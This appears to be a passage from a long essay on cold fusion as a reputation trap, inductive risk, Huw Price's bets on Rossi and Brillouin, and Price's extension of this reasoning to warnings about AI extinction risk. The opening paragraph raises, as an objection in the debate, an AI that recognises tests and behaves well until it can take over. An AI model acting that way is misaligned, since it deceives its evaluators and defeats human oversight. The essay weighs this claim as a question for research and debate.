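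*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes its most useful challenge to a narrower claim, Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people will get only one attempt at aligning a system that could kill them. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI is powerful enough to cause trouble but not to take over, so developers can find and correct faults as they did with cars and aircraft. S.K. objects that a system might recognise tests and behave well until it could succeed in taking over. Researchers can investigate this in existing systems by looking for signs that a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, so at least part of the dispute is open to evidence.

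Another reply, *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, accepts that the case for catastrophe is hard to test but says this doesn't make it wrong. Its author, who is fairly optimistic about alignment, thinks much of the disagreement comes from different priors. Optimists start from the record of earlier technologies and expect pessimists to prove the danger, while pessimists start from the idea of building something more powerful than humanity and expect optimists to prove it safe.

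Someone who accepts both premises still has to decide what "little credence" means. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligent AI with current methods, and that belief needs very strong evidence. Believing that the chance is a few percent needs far less, and the sceptical argument does not rule out a chance that size. A person can think a catastrophe very unlikely and still agree with *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* that a 1 percent chance would justify precautions.

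## How a rejected field becomes untouchable

Bayes' rule helps only people who look at new evidence. After 1989 most scientists stopped looking at evidence for cold fusion, and anyone who examined it with an open mind risked sharing its bad reputation. Price calls such a field a reputation trap, and he thinks it damaged his own standing. In 2017 a science journalist proposed one of his essays on cold fusion for an annual collection of Australian science writing, and a physicist on the committee vetoed it. But the essay also took Andrea Rossi's reactor seriously, so the physicist may simply have thought it was wrong. In many such cases the motive is hard to tell, because editors write much the same rejection letter whether they are avoiding a disgraced subject or turning down a bad paper.

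### Disbelief, self-deception and fraud

A field becomes a reputation trap when people are penalized for looking into it, and disbelief alone does not have that effect. In *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?* (1994), Goodstein said that he did not believe in cold fusion. He was vice provost of Caltech, a friend of the colleagues who had attacked the claim in Baltimore, and an old friend of Francesco Scaramuzzi, whose group at Frascati had reported neutron bursts in 1989 and later reported heat. Goodstein looked at Scaramuzzi's cells and data and found them impressive, but still thought the theoretical objections were sound. Someone who disbelieves but is still willing to look at the evidence can change their mind.

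Critics often call cold fusion "pathological science", which is a different idea. The chemist Irving Langmuir introduced the term in a 1953 talk at General Electric about "the science of things that aren't so", later published as *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968). In the passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Pathological Science Quotes*, he describes honest researchers who get false results because they do not understand how easily people fool themselves.

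Rousseau (1992), in *Case Studies in Pathological Science*, applied Langmuir's idea of pathological science to cold fusion. He reduced Langmuir's symptoms to two: an effect near the limit of detection and a readiness to ignore established theory. He added a third, which he thought mattered most: the researchers never do the experiment that could prove them wrong, and if somebody else does it, they find a reason to reject the result.

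Cold fusion partly fits this description. The neutron counts were close to background, and Fleischmann and Pons published no light-water controls. *An Embarrassing Editorial* (Kowalski, 2003) reproduces an article by David Lindley, an associate editor of *Nature*, that describes a disputed negative result. Pons said that one of the cells Salamon's team was monitoring had produced excess heat for two hours, but that a power cut had shut down the detectors at the time. The team replied that neutrons would have left some radioactivity in the detector, and that they found none when the power returned. The claimed heat fits Langmuir's pattern less well, because ten watts per cubic centimetre is far above the limit of detection.

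Langmuir's term "pathological science" describes how the people making a claim deceive themselves, while Price's "reputation trap" describes how everyone else treats them. A field can suffer from both at once, and researchers in a reputation trap can still be right.

Rousseau's own experience shows that a mistaken field can end without becoming untouchable. In the 1960s chemists reported "polywater", a thick form of water that condensed in fine glass tubes. Its supporters cited its unusual infrared spectrum as evidence. After a game of handball, Rousseau wrung out his shirt, measured the spectrum of his sweat, and found that it closely resembled polywater's. The supposed new form of water was organic contamination, and nearly all the research stopped after he published this. Critics of cold fusion found several ways to get false heat readings, but no single error that explained every report,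 so some researchers still had a reason to continue.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive. Goodstein's duties at Caltech included investigating allegations of fraud. In a later book, which Messinger and colleagues quote, he concluded that both sides of the cold fusion dispute had made honest errors. Many scientists were less careful to distinguish error from fraud. According to a biography of the physicist Julian Schwinger, by the summer of 1989 most people thought the subject "pathological at best, fraudulent at worst".

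### From failure to disgrace

Goodstein's essay supplies most of the steps by which a reputation trap forms:

1. A claim fails in public.
2. Scientists who keep working on it lose standing.
3. Journals stop considering their papers.
4. Without outside critics, and feeling under attack, the group criticises itself less.
5. Poor work accumulates.
6. Outsiders see the poor work and conclude that they were right to stay away, so standing falls further.

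Cold fusion failed publicly in Baltimore on 1 May 1989, and *Nature* did much to make it a disgrace. Messinger and colleagues suggest that the journal's editor, John Maddox, had reason to be strict because critics had attacked *Nature* for publishing Benveniste's paper less than a year before. In March 1990 Maddox ran an editorial headed "Farewell (Not Fond) to Cold Fusion". In the same issue, Lindley asked whether "unrestrained mockery" might have finished the affair sooner.

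Lindley asked for mockery because politeness had been unconvincing. In the first weeks, most experts whom reporters asked for comment had said politely that the idea was interesting and that they needed more details. Next to the confidence of Fleischmann and Pons, this sounded like the grumbling of people who knew they had lost. Lindley preferred the manner of Lord Kelvin, who had dismissed the geologists' timescale, and Ernest Rutherford, who had called practical atomic energy "moonshine". Messinger and colleagues object that both men were wrong, but Lindley knew that. His point was that their mistakes had hardly hurt their reputations. This is a poor argument for mockery, because if a famous scientist loses nothing by ridiculing a true idea, his ridicule is weak evidence that an idea is false.

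Ridicule spread well beyond *Nature*. *Stone Cold*, Wade's review of a book on the affair, called cold fusion a "seriously cracked" idea and its story hilarious. Fleischmann and Pons were hostile too, and accused *Nature* of "cultural fascism". *Douglas R.O. Morrison's Cold Fusion News* reported that nine of the ten people who wrote the paper on Pons's cells had received legal letters, as had Lindley and Morrison himself. The tenth worked for the National Cold Fusion Institute. The letters gave sceptics who were thinking of testing the claims another reason not to.

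### What happened to people who took an interest

Schwinger, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on quantum electrodynamics, treated the heat reported by Fleischmann and Pons as a working hypothesis, without claiming that they were right. He asked whether the regular arrangement of atoms in a metal could make nuclei fuse. In August 1989 he sent a paper proposing several experiments to *Physical Review Letters*. The reviewers complained that he had not proved his assumptions, and the journal rejected the paper. He resigned from the American Physical Society, which publishes the journal, and wrote that he had expected difficulty but not contempt.

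The rejection is not good evidence of a trap, because known physics was heavily against any mechanism of this kind and referees could reasonably ask for more than a hypothesis. His biographers' later explanation of his interest is more revealing. They attributed it to sympathy for the underdog, because physicists had earlier dismissed another of his theories. They may be right, but they were looking for a personal cause where they would normally have looked for a scientific one.

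In 2009 the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked Robert Duncan, vice chancellor for research at the University of Missouri and an expert in measuring energy, to inspect an Israeli laboratory that reported excess heat. Duncan had assumed that cold fusion was dead, but after two days in the laboratory he said on air that the heat seemed real. By his account, a prominent professor then telephoned him in a rage. The professor refused Duncan's offer to go through the data with him, said that high-calibre physicists had already done so, and called him one of "you charlatans".

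We have only Duncan's account of the call, and two days is not long to find a subtle fault in a calorimeter. But the caller was not disputing the measurements. Duncan's career survived, and in 2012 he founded an institute at Missouri for research in the field with $5.5 million from a donor. A vice chancellor can withstand an angry phone call much more easily than a postdoctoral researcher looking for a job can. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, said that people who had tried such work over the years considered it a "career ender".

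Even sympathy for cold fusion researchers could attract criticism. Chubb (2010), a supporter of the field, complains in the letter *Cold fusion and reproducibility* that a reviewer had treated Goodstein's sympathy for them as misguided. Goodstein had never endorsed their conclusion.

### Papers that nobody would review

Goodstein wrote that by 1994 refereed journals almost never published cold fusion papers, so the work missed the criticism that refereeing normally brings. Edmund Storms, one of the field's researchers, offered a review article to one journal after another. None asked to see the text, according to his message in *Julian Schwinger and cold fusion* (Kowalski, 2003).

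The preprint server arXiv also refused papers on cold fusion for many years. This is harder to defend than a journal's refusal, because readers do not assume that referees have approved the papers on arXiv. The refusals also kept critics from seeing the evidence. In 2015 two Swedish physicists, Rickard Lundin and Hans Lidgren, reported that a plasma physics journal had declined to send their paper to referees and that arXiv had then rejected it.

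Their paper, however, proposed a mechanism for the heat from Rossi's reactor. Rossi's American backer, Industrial Heat, was not convinced by a year-long test and declined to pay him $89 million. Rossi sued, then settled in 2017, and Price later acknowledged evidence that Rossi had been dishonest in his dealings with the company. Referees who spent weeks on a theory of that reactor would probably have wasted their time.

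### What isolation did to the work

In December 1993, 250 scientists met on Maui for the fourth international conference on cold fusion. They presented more than 150 papers, and Fleischmann and Pons came from a laboratory that a Toyota subsidiary had built for them in Nice. Goodstein thought it looked like any other scientific meeting, except that the participants felt besieged and tended to accept one another's results for fear of giving outsiders ammunition. He wrote that "crackpots flourish" in such conditions and make matters worse for the serious researchers.

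He saw a mild case of this when Scaramuzzi reported on the conference to physicists at the University of Rome. Scaramuzzi's own cells had produced heat with heavy water but never with ordinary water, the control critics had demanded. Other groups at Maui had reported heat with ordinary water. If they were right, deuterium fusion could not be the whole explanation, and if they were wrong, the same errors might affect the heavy-water results. Scaramuzzi said only that in his opinion the results "have not been consolidated". In a healthier field, someone would have advanced their career by settling the question.

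Secrecy made this worse. With little public money, many researchers depended on investors or hoped to start companies. Michael McKubre, one of the field's leaders, wrote in 2017 that the pursuit of fame and wealth had stifled collaboration, and admitted keeping secrets himself.

At the Rome seminar, Scaramuzzi had answers to the main criticisms that Nathan Lewis had made in Baltimore. His group's cell averaged the temperature instead of measuring it at one point, and other groups had measured far more heat than a cell could have stored beforehand. He also described the loading threshold that might explain why so many cells had failed. The senior professors listened politely, but Goodstein could tell from their questions that they had not taken it in. They left feeling sorry that a fine scientist had not given up his obsession. Goodstein did not blame them, and thought any mainstream audience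 would have reacted the same way. But he wrote that the experiments needed "accomplished rivals intent on proving them wrong", and no such rivals were left.

### How the boundary was drawn, and life outside it

Sociologists have studied how scientists decided whether cold fusion was legitimate science. In *The Golem* (1993), Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch treat it as fairly ordinary science that happened in public. Collins had earlier described a problem he called the experimenter's regress. Scientists usually judge whether an experiment was done well by whether it gave the right result, which they can't do when nobody knows whether the effect exists. Supporters of cold fusion could therefore blame the cell when an experiment showed no excess heat, while critics could blame the calorimeter when one did. Measurements alone can't settle such a dispute, and the experimenters' reputations often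 help decide it.

Thomas Gieryn's *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1999) describes boundary-work, his term for people's efforts to place a claim inside or outside science. In cold fusion, the press conference and the appeal to Congress first helped present the Utah chemists as great discoverers. Critics later used the same events to argue that the two men had left science for publicity and politics. Gieryn's account is consistent with the critics being right. The missing neutrons were strong evidence against fusion regardless of anyone's reputation, but reputation had more influence on the dispute over unexplained heat.

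Bart Simon's *Undead Science* (2002) follows the researchers who carried on after most scientists considered the question closed. The title refers to a field that is officially dead but still has experiments, conferences and disputes. The field needed money from people who did not depend on mainstream approval. According to Goodstein, the American electricity industry's research institute paid for some work "just in case", and Japan's trade ministry promised $30 million over four years. In Italy, Scaramuzzi's agency had been without a budget for four months when he announced in 1989 that he had detected neutrons. Parliament approved its funding within days, so it was hard for the agency to tell him to stop.

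The field also kept changing its name. The Japanese programme was called "New Hydrogen Energy", and others preferred LENR or, from 2002, "condensed matter nuclear science". When a NASA group reported fusion inside a metal in 2020, one of its physicists insisted that it was "*not* cold fusion". Price regards this as hair-splitting to avoid the stigma. The group probably did have the stigma in mind, but the distinction is real, because the NASA team started the reaction with energetic photons, while Fleischmann and Pons used only an electric current.

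### How funding restored some standing

Google's programme found no evidence of cold fusion, yet the field's reputation improved when *Nature* published that result in 2019. Curtis Berlinguette, who led the paper, soon listed cold fusion on his university web page among the risky projects his group liked to take on. Gotzmer said the Google paper had prompted his Navy laboratory to organise a joint investigation with other government laboratories. The European Union mentioned Google's support in its description of HERMES, one of the two projects it funded, and a Japanese boiler manufacturer alluded to that support when announcing a partnership with a cold fusion company. ARPA-E then offered American researchers federal money, and its director said others had "shied away" from the subject. By 2024 arXiv was accepting at least some papers in the field.

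These organisations were partly responding to a respected company's willingness to look, which made it safer for them to look too. The physics had not changed in the field's favour, and their grants did not confirm the effect any more than *Nature*'s mockery had refuted it. The field's recovery was incomplete. The issue of *Nature* that carried the Google paper included a commentary whose introduction called the Utah claims "long-discredited" and the subject pathological science.

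### The case for shunning

Scientists have limited time, and it takes much longer to refute a bad idea than to propose one. Proposals to explain cold fusion kept arriving, and each needed its own careful reply. Lindley wrote that *Nature* had received a "barely imaginable" quantity of letters about cold fusion and had sent only a few of them to reviewers. Some theorists pointed out that electrons in palladium can behave as if they were several times heavier than usual, and a heavier electron would pull two deuterium nuclei closer together, much as a muon does. The idea sounds reasonable but fails because an electron has this extra mass only while it moves together with the others in the metal. One that separates from them to bind two nuclei has its ordinary mass again. Another popular theory relied on an effect of about ten percent to close a gap that Lindley put at 60 powers of ten.

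Price accepts that far more fringe ideas have failed than have been vindicated, and that reputation traps help keep ordinary science stable. A field's bad reputation saves each new student from spending a year relearning what an earlier generation found. Scientists also don't owe every claimant a hearing. *Fusion Flap Proved an Elementary Axiom*, published in the Los Angeles Times in 1989, argued that the discoverer has to show that nature has not fooled him. *From the Editor*, a 2019 magazine column, quotes a chemist's view that scientists behaved properly because they tried to replicate the work and, when they could not, "said so".

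This is a good argument for ignoring most papers on cold fusion, but a much weaker one for punishing people who choose to read them. Duncan spent his own time in Israel, and the professor who telephoned him could have saved time by ignoring him. Colleagues do have a right to object when a vice chancellor goes on television, because he lends his university's name to a claim and may attract investors to it, but they can do so by criticizing his measurements. Price would like scientists to stop using words such as "crank" and "crackpot". These words insult a person as well as describing a view, and editors can reject papers without them.

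### Is the dismissal circular?

Price's most serious charge is that the reasoning is circular. Scientists ignore new results because they know that cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know this because attempts to replicate it failed in 1989. But new results should be able to overturn old failures. Price adds that theory doesn't justify ignoring the new results either, because physicists tell him that cold fusion is very unlikely, not impossible. If theory had ruled it out, he says, nobody would have needed to make a fuss about the replications.

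The charge is only partly right. Theory and failed replications can together make a claim very improbable, even if neither disproves it. A scientist who knows about both can reasonably expect the next report of excess heat to be another mistake and decide to read something else. This reasoning relies on old evidence and isn't circular. It also worked well for Rossi's reactor, where people who never looked at the reports came closer to the truth than Price did after following them for years.

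The reasoning becomes circular when people refuse to look at new work and then count the absence of good new work as further evidence against the effect. Suppose thirty years of normal research would have had a 90 percent chance of producing a convincing experiment if the effect were real, and no chance if it were not. Thirty years without one would then cut the odds that the effect is real by a factor of ten. If stigma had reduced that 90 percent to 30 percent, the same thirty years would cut the odds by less than a third.

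Cold fusion probably lies between these cases. It had far less money and talent than an ordinary field of comparable promise, but Toyota, the Japanese government and later Google funded work on it, and none of that work produced an experiment that works on demand. Goodstein pointed out that such an experiment would have ended the argument at once. High-temperature superconductors also conflicted with theory when two physicists in Switzerland announced them in 1986, but any competent laboratory could make a sample and test it.

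An erratic effect can't be reproduced on demand, so its supporters depend more than most on critics who are willing to look at the evidence. The threshold that Scaramuzzi described in Rome has not led to a reliable experiment, but the professors who heard him could not have predicted that from the failures of 1989.

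## What it costs to dismiss a true claim

Scientists who ignored Andrea Rossi's reactor saved time and missed nothing. But ignoring a claim can do great harm if it turns out to be both true and important. Philosophers of science call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". Huw Price argues for listening to unlikely warnings because wrongly rejecting a claim (a false negative) sometimes does far more harm than wrongly accepting it (a false positive).

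### How much evidence is enough

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Rudner (1953) made the classic argument that how strong the evidence for a scientific hypothesis must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. A company should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

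Some philosophers replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. Richard Jeffrey thought their job was to assign probabilities and leave decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 2 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2 percent. Isaac Levi objected that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act, and that only decisions about action need values. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that later defenders of the argument have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Levi.

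In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) answers Jeffrey better than Rudner does, because she shows that scientists face inductive risk long before they have a probability to report. She uses the example of laboratory tests for whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must choose how large a difference between the exposed and unexposed groups will count as a real effect. A stricter standard makes it more likely that a harmful chemical will pass as safe, but less likely that a harmless one will look dangerous. Only a better test, such as one with more animals, reduces both errors. Scientists make many such choices that officials never see, so they can't leave it entirely to officials to weigh the consequences.

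In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) defend a similar view against Brian MacGillivray, who wants risk assessment to stay free of values. They accept that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument, but say no formal method can settle every trade-off in an inquiry.

Douglas agrees with Carl Hempel, the philosopher who introduced the term "inductive risk", that value judgements can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it. They are relevant only to how much evidence is enough.

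Some institutions already work this way. Douglas points out in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* (2007) that emergency rooms test many healthy people to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Arithmetic supports both policies. If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as testing a healthy patient, a doctor should test anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of having one. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when it is more than 90 percent sure.

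### When a claim is worth investigating

The simplest rule for an unlikely claim compares the cost of looking with the loss that looking could avoid:

investigate if probability × loss avoided > cost of looking

The threshold probability is therefore the cost of testing a claim divided by the loss from dismissing it if it is true. Suppose that cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion if real, and that $10 million of experiments would settle whether it is. *IEEE Spectrum* reported that Google spent $10 million on the subject. The threshold is then 1 in 100,000. The illustrative calculation from the eighteen laboratories of 1989 gave cold fusion a probability of about 0.2 percent, which is 200 times the threshold, so even someone who is 99.8 percent sure that cold fusion is an error should pay for the experiments.

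However, experiments might miss an erratic effect. If each $10 million programme has only an even chance of finding a real effect, the threshold for funding doubles to 1 in 50,000, and each failure roughly halves the probability that the effect exists. If that probability starts at 0.2 percent, a funder following the rule would pay for seven failed programmes but not an eighth.

The size of the loss matters just as much. The loss is only the value cold fusion would add to other sources of clean energy, not the value of clean energy as a whole. If that added value were $10 billion, the first programme would barely break even.

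Investigating a claim is different from acting on it at great expense. Spending $100 billion on cold fusion power stations before anyone had confirmed the effect would need at least a 10 percent chance of success to break even, assuming a payoff of $1 trillion. It would be foolish even at 10 percent, because $10 million of experiments could first show whether the stations would work. Believing the claim is different from both, and has to wait for the evidence.

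Ira Magaziner used the same rule in 1989 to argue for funding cold fusion, but he gave no figure for the probability, and the rule can't be used to calculate one.

### Cold fusion as a model for warnings

Price became interested in cold fusion late in 2011. A few months later, he began planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees, the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and others. He told Rees that people thought some of the centre's subjects were "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project mattered. They hoped Cambridge's reputation would help neglected risks get attention.

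Price saw cold fusion as a real case of a reputation trap. In a 2015 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, he argued that science usually corrects its mistakes eventually, but that the delay can do harm. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren eventually won a Nobel prize for showing that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, but patients would have had better treatment if doctors had listened earlier. Price asked readers to imagine the same delay in listening to someone who had noticed a new route to a pandemic.

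He thought the consequences of being wrong about cold fusion followed the same pattern. Investigating it would waste a little time and money if it was false, while ignoring it could waste a generation of progress on clean energy if it was true. He proposed a large prize for the first reliable replication. When *New Scientist* wrote in 2016 that there was "no compelling reason to think cold fusion will work", he replied that the magazine had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. He wrote that a ship's captain needs a good reason to be confident that there are no icebergs ahead, and does not wait for a compelling reason to think there are some.

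In 2019 Price suggested that a 5 percent chance of being real should be enough for cold fusion to deserve serious attention. He meant this as a generous concession to his critics, many of whom thought the chance was much lower. But it made his case depend unnecessarily on the chance being that high. With $1 trillion at stake, a chance far below 5 percent would justify some experiments, so he didn't need to persuade anyone that the evidence was as good as he thought.

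### The bets on Rossi and Brillouin Energy

His own estimates were much higher than 5 percent, and he bet on them. Rossi's device, the E-Cat, supposedly produced heat by forcing hot hydrogen into nickel powder and turning some of the nickel into copper. Physicists who examined the claim in 2011 noticed that the copper had the same isotope mixture as ordinary copper, and that nobody near the device had been harmed by the gamma rays it should have produced. In 2014 Swedish and Italian physicists ran an E-Cat for 32 days in a laboratory Rossi had not supplied, and reported far more heat than chemistry could explain. But Rossi helped load and remove the fuel, so the test could not rule out tampering.

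Price found these reports encouraging. Early in 2016 he bet several critics, at long odds, on Rossi and on Robert Godes, whose company Brillouin Energy was developing a reactor in Berkeley, California. Price would win if, within three years, either man produced evidence that made it more than 50 percent likely that his technology gave off substantial excess heat. If the two sides disagreed, three judges would decide. The proceeds would go to research on existential risk.

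In March 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not succeeded but argued that Brillouin had. Francis Tanzella, an experienced cold fusion researcher at SRI International, had tested the company's reactors and written three favourable reports. The excess heat in these reports grew from a few milliwatts in 2016 to several watts in 2018, and Brillouin later claimed about 50 watts. Price thought it "greatly more likely than not" that the device worked, because otherwise both the company and Tanzella's team would have to be incompetent or dishonest. He overlooked the most common explanation for a wrong result, which is that capable and honest people have made a mistake they haven't found.

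The judges, all physicists, ruled against Price in mid-2019. Neither Rossi nor Brillouin had reached 50 percent. Price replied that the important question was whether the field met the lower bar for attention, and said the judges were more open to that idea than some of his opponents. He also pointed to Google's programme, which had just become public. Google had found no excess heat, but it had thought the search worthwhile for much the same reason he did.

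The reply is logically sound, because a claim can be well under 50 percent likely on the evidence and still justify an experiment. The bets may also have been reasonable, since at odds of ten to one a bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of winning above about 9 percent. But he was wrong to conclude in 2019, after three years of following the evidence, that Brillouin had probably succeeded.

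Losing did not make Price more cautious. In 2022 he gave at least an 80 percent chance that Clean Planet, a Japanese company, had devices producing heat that chemistry could not explain. He asked readers to look at the company's published progress timeline and decide how likely it was that the claims were true, that someone had made a gross error, or that someone was being deceptive. He thought deception extremely unlikely and error rather unlikely, so he favored the claims being true, but that was unlikely too. Either an error or a real effect would lead a company to publish the same timeline, so if error had a 1 in 20 chance beforehand and a real effect had a 1 in 500 chance, error would still be 25 times as likely. Clean Planet and its partner planned to sell boilers by 2023, but by 2026 no group had released a working reactor.

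His record shows the risk of following his advice. People who look into an unlikely claim read mostly what its supporters write, and may come to believe it on evidence that justified only a closer look.

### From cold fusion to AI

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with the risks AI already posed. It contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of "actual risks". In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) called this dismissal "inappropriate and irresponsible" and asked the journal to reconsider. Matthew Connelly, a historian, was then director of the centre Price had helped to found.

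Price (2024) developed the argument alone in *Big bang, low bar*. The title is a slogan for the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. The paper never mentions cold fusion, but its opening words about safety, "from aviation to zoo keeping", are almost the same as those that open his 2019 article on cold fusion.

He mainly criticises *Nature*'s editors. He says he chose them because he would rather criticise an institution than named people, and because few voices in science have as much influence. He also briefly criticises a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical", and academics who have made similar remarks. His first main complaint about the *Nature* editorial is that the editors could not have had the expertise to be as confident as they needed to be to dismiss such a large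 risk, especially when leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley took it seriously. His second is that they questioned the motives of those giving the warning, by suggesting that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation.

Price compares this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, argued for hours that the weather was too cold to launch. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The seals failed and seven people died. NASA's managers had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

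He then asks what level of risk would be acceptable for AI that could destroy humanity. He takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit, and concludes that the bar for taking the risk seriously is extremely low.

This argument combines the level of risk that people should accept, which depends on what they gain by accepting it, with the level that deserves investigation, which depends on how much time and money the investigation takes. *Nature*'s editors were discouraging discussion, which takes little of either, so the principle is a fair criticism of them. It does not show that governments should stop any AI system whose risk might exceed 1 in 10 million. Nobody can estimate such a small risk for a new technology, so that standard would forbid almost all of them.

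Price also advises people facing a new risk to listen to the experts. Warnings about AI do better on this test than cold fusion, because AI experts are divided about catastrophe, while most experts on nuclear reactions rejected cold fusion.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

As the loss in the rule grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and a large enough loss seems to justify anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) gives a version in which a stranger who says he is a wizard offers Blaise Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for Pascal's wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if there is any chance that he isn't, he can promise enough happy days to make the exchange look worthwhile.

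One answer is that bigger promises are less believable, so the wizard gains nothing by raising his offer if his credibility falls at least as fast. Pascal also has no more reason to expect vast happiness from handing over his wallet than vast misery. These arguments work against a stranger with no evidence, but less well against a warning with some evidence behind it.

Price calls the objection reasonable but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Many estimates are around 1 percent or higher. Cremer and Kemp object that this answer only avoids the problem. It helps only with AI, and only for people who trust the estimates. They suggest that a risk should pass a plausibility test before anyone multiplies its probability by its consequences.

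Such a test needs care, because some very small risks deserve attention. Before a new particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, physicists had to consider whether its collisions could destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that the government based its approval of the experiments partly on a safety assessment that handled risk very badly. The physicists revised the assessment, but the laboratory apparently never sought approval again. Ignoring any risk below one in a million would have made the assessment unnecessary, yet a one in a million chance of killing everyone is clearly too high for a physics experiment.

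Much of the trouble comes from how people measure the loss. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 deaths on average. If society will pay $10 million to save a life, removing that risk is worth $8 billion, a large but limited sum. The figures become extreme when people also count everyone who might live in the distant future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded on that basis that even the smallest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp reject this reasoning because it depends on guesses about probability and on moral views that most people may not share. The case for investigating AI risk doesn't require such reasoning.

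### What false alarms cost

Price wrote that a false positive about cold fusion would do very little harm. That is true if it leads only to a failed experiment, but people who believed the claims lost much more. Utah lost $5 million, and Rossi's American backer spent three years failing to reproduce his results. A false warning can also make people less willing to listen to the next one.

The rule can include these costs. Suppose a drastic measure would prevent a $1 trillion loss if a warning is true, but do $50 billion of damage if it is false. The measure is worthwhile only if the warning has at least about a 5 percent chance of being true. This threshold is thousands of times higher than the one for a $10 million investigation with the same amount at stake, so a person can consistently support the investigation and oppose the measure.

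*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, warns that focusing attention on extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI can do now. All four authors work on AI, three at Canadian universities and one at Google. Price answers that people can worry about both and that good regulation has to cover both anyway, though he admits that time and money are limited. His answer works best for measures that help with both kinds of risk, such as testing systems before release, and less well when a research funder has to choose between them.

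### Too many claims to check

Thousands of fringe claims involve enormous benefits or disasters, and many would pass the threshold if someone took their stated stakes at face value. Investigating 1,000 of them at $10 million each would cost $10 billion. Price raised this problem in 2015, asking how science could avoid harmful reputation traps without "opening the floodgates", and said he wasn't sure. The remedies he later proposed, such as more humility and fewer insults, would help unusual claims get a hearing without helping anyone choose among them.

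If a funder with a fixed budget ranked claims by expected benefit per dollar, claimants could improve their ranking by promising more, and the ranking would depend on small probabilities that nobody can estimate well. Cremer and Kemp see a similar bias in research on existential risk. They argue that speculative dangers such as AI get priority over climate change partly because there is less evidence to limit the stories people can tell about them.

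Starting with the simplest informative test makes people less likely to dismiss a true claim. The Australian businessman Dick Smith offered Rossi $1 million to demonstrate the E-Cat while observers measured all the electricity going in, including any through the earth wire. Rossi refused. A working reactor would have passed easily, so his refusal was good evidence that the E-Cat didn't work, and it cost Smith nothing. Few warnings about future technology can be tested so simply, but people who give them can at least say what evidence would change their minds.

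### When precaution does harm

Cremer and Kemp worry most about what people do after they accept a warning. They call the harm that a response may cause "response risk" and say that research on existential risk has largely ignored it. Their main historical example is nuclear war, which was a real danger. Fear of it led the United States to give the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons and to greatly expand military secrecy. Those changes made the country less democratic without clearly making it safer.

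They call a government's habit of seizing emergency powers in a crisis the "Stomp Reflex". One study they cite found that governments that used more emergency provisions after natural disasters had more deaths, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This finding doesn't support the assumption that stronger powers save lives, though it also doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since weak governments may both declare more emergencies and protect people badly. They fear that the threat of extinction could excuse much worse, and cite Bostrom's discussion of a world where everyone wears cameras and microphones so the authorities can stop anyone from building a devastating weapon.

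The rule should count response risk, the harm that acting on a claim could do. This raises the threshold for surveillance or emergency powers far more than for research. Cremer and Kemp still take dangerous technology seriously. They complain that researchers too readily dismiss bans and moratoriums on it, and they want ordinary citizens to help decide which risks are worth taking.

Their argument also shows that investigating a danger can create some of that danger. A failed cold fusion experiment leaves the world much as it was, but research on making advanced AI safe can involve building more advanced AI. Cremer and Kemp criticise policy proposals that recommend such research instead of delaying or stopping development.

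## How arguments about AI risk are published and checked

Anyone deciding whether to investigate a warning about AI will want to know who has already checked it. The Utah claim rested on one eight-page paper, while the case for catastrophic AI risk has developed over about 25 years in essays, forum threads, books, preprints, company reports and refereed papers. Some of these have received far more scrutiny than others.

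### Where the arguments appear

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, modern alignment research grew out of the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote mostly for blogs, and his essays became the founding texts of LessWrong, a discussion site that opened in 2009. But some of the main ideas began in universities. In a 2003 philosophy paper, Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, popularised the story of a machine that turns everything into paperclips. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much larger audience.

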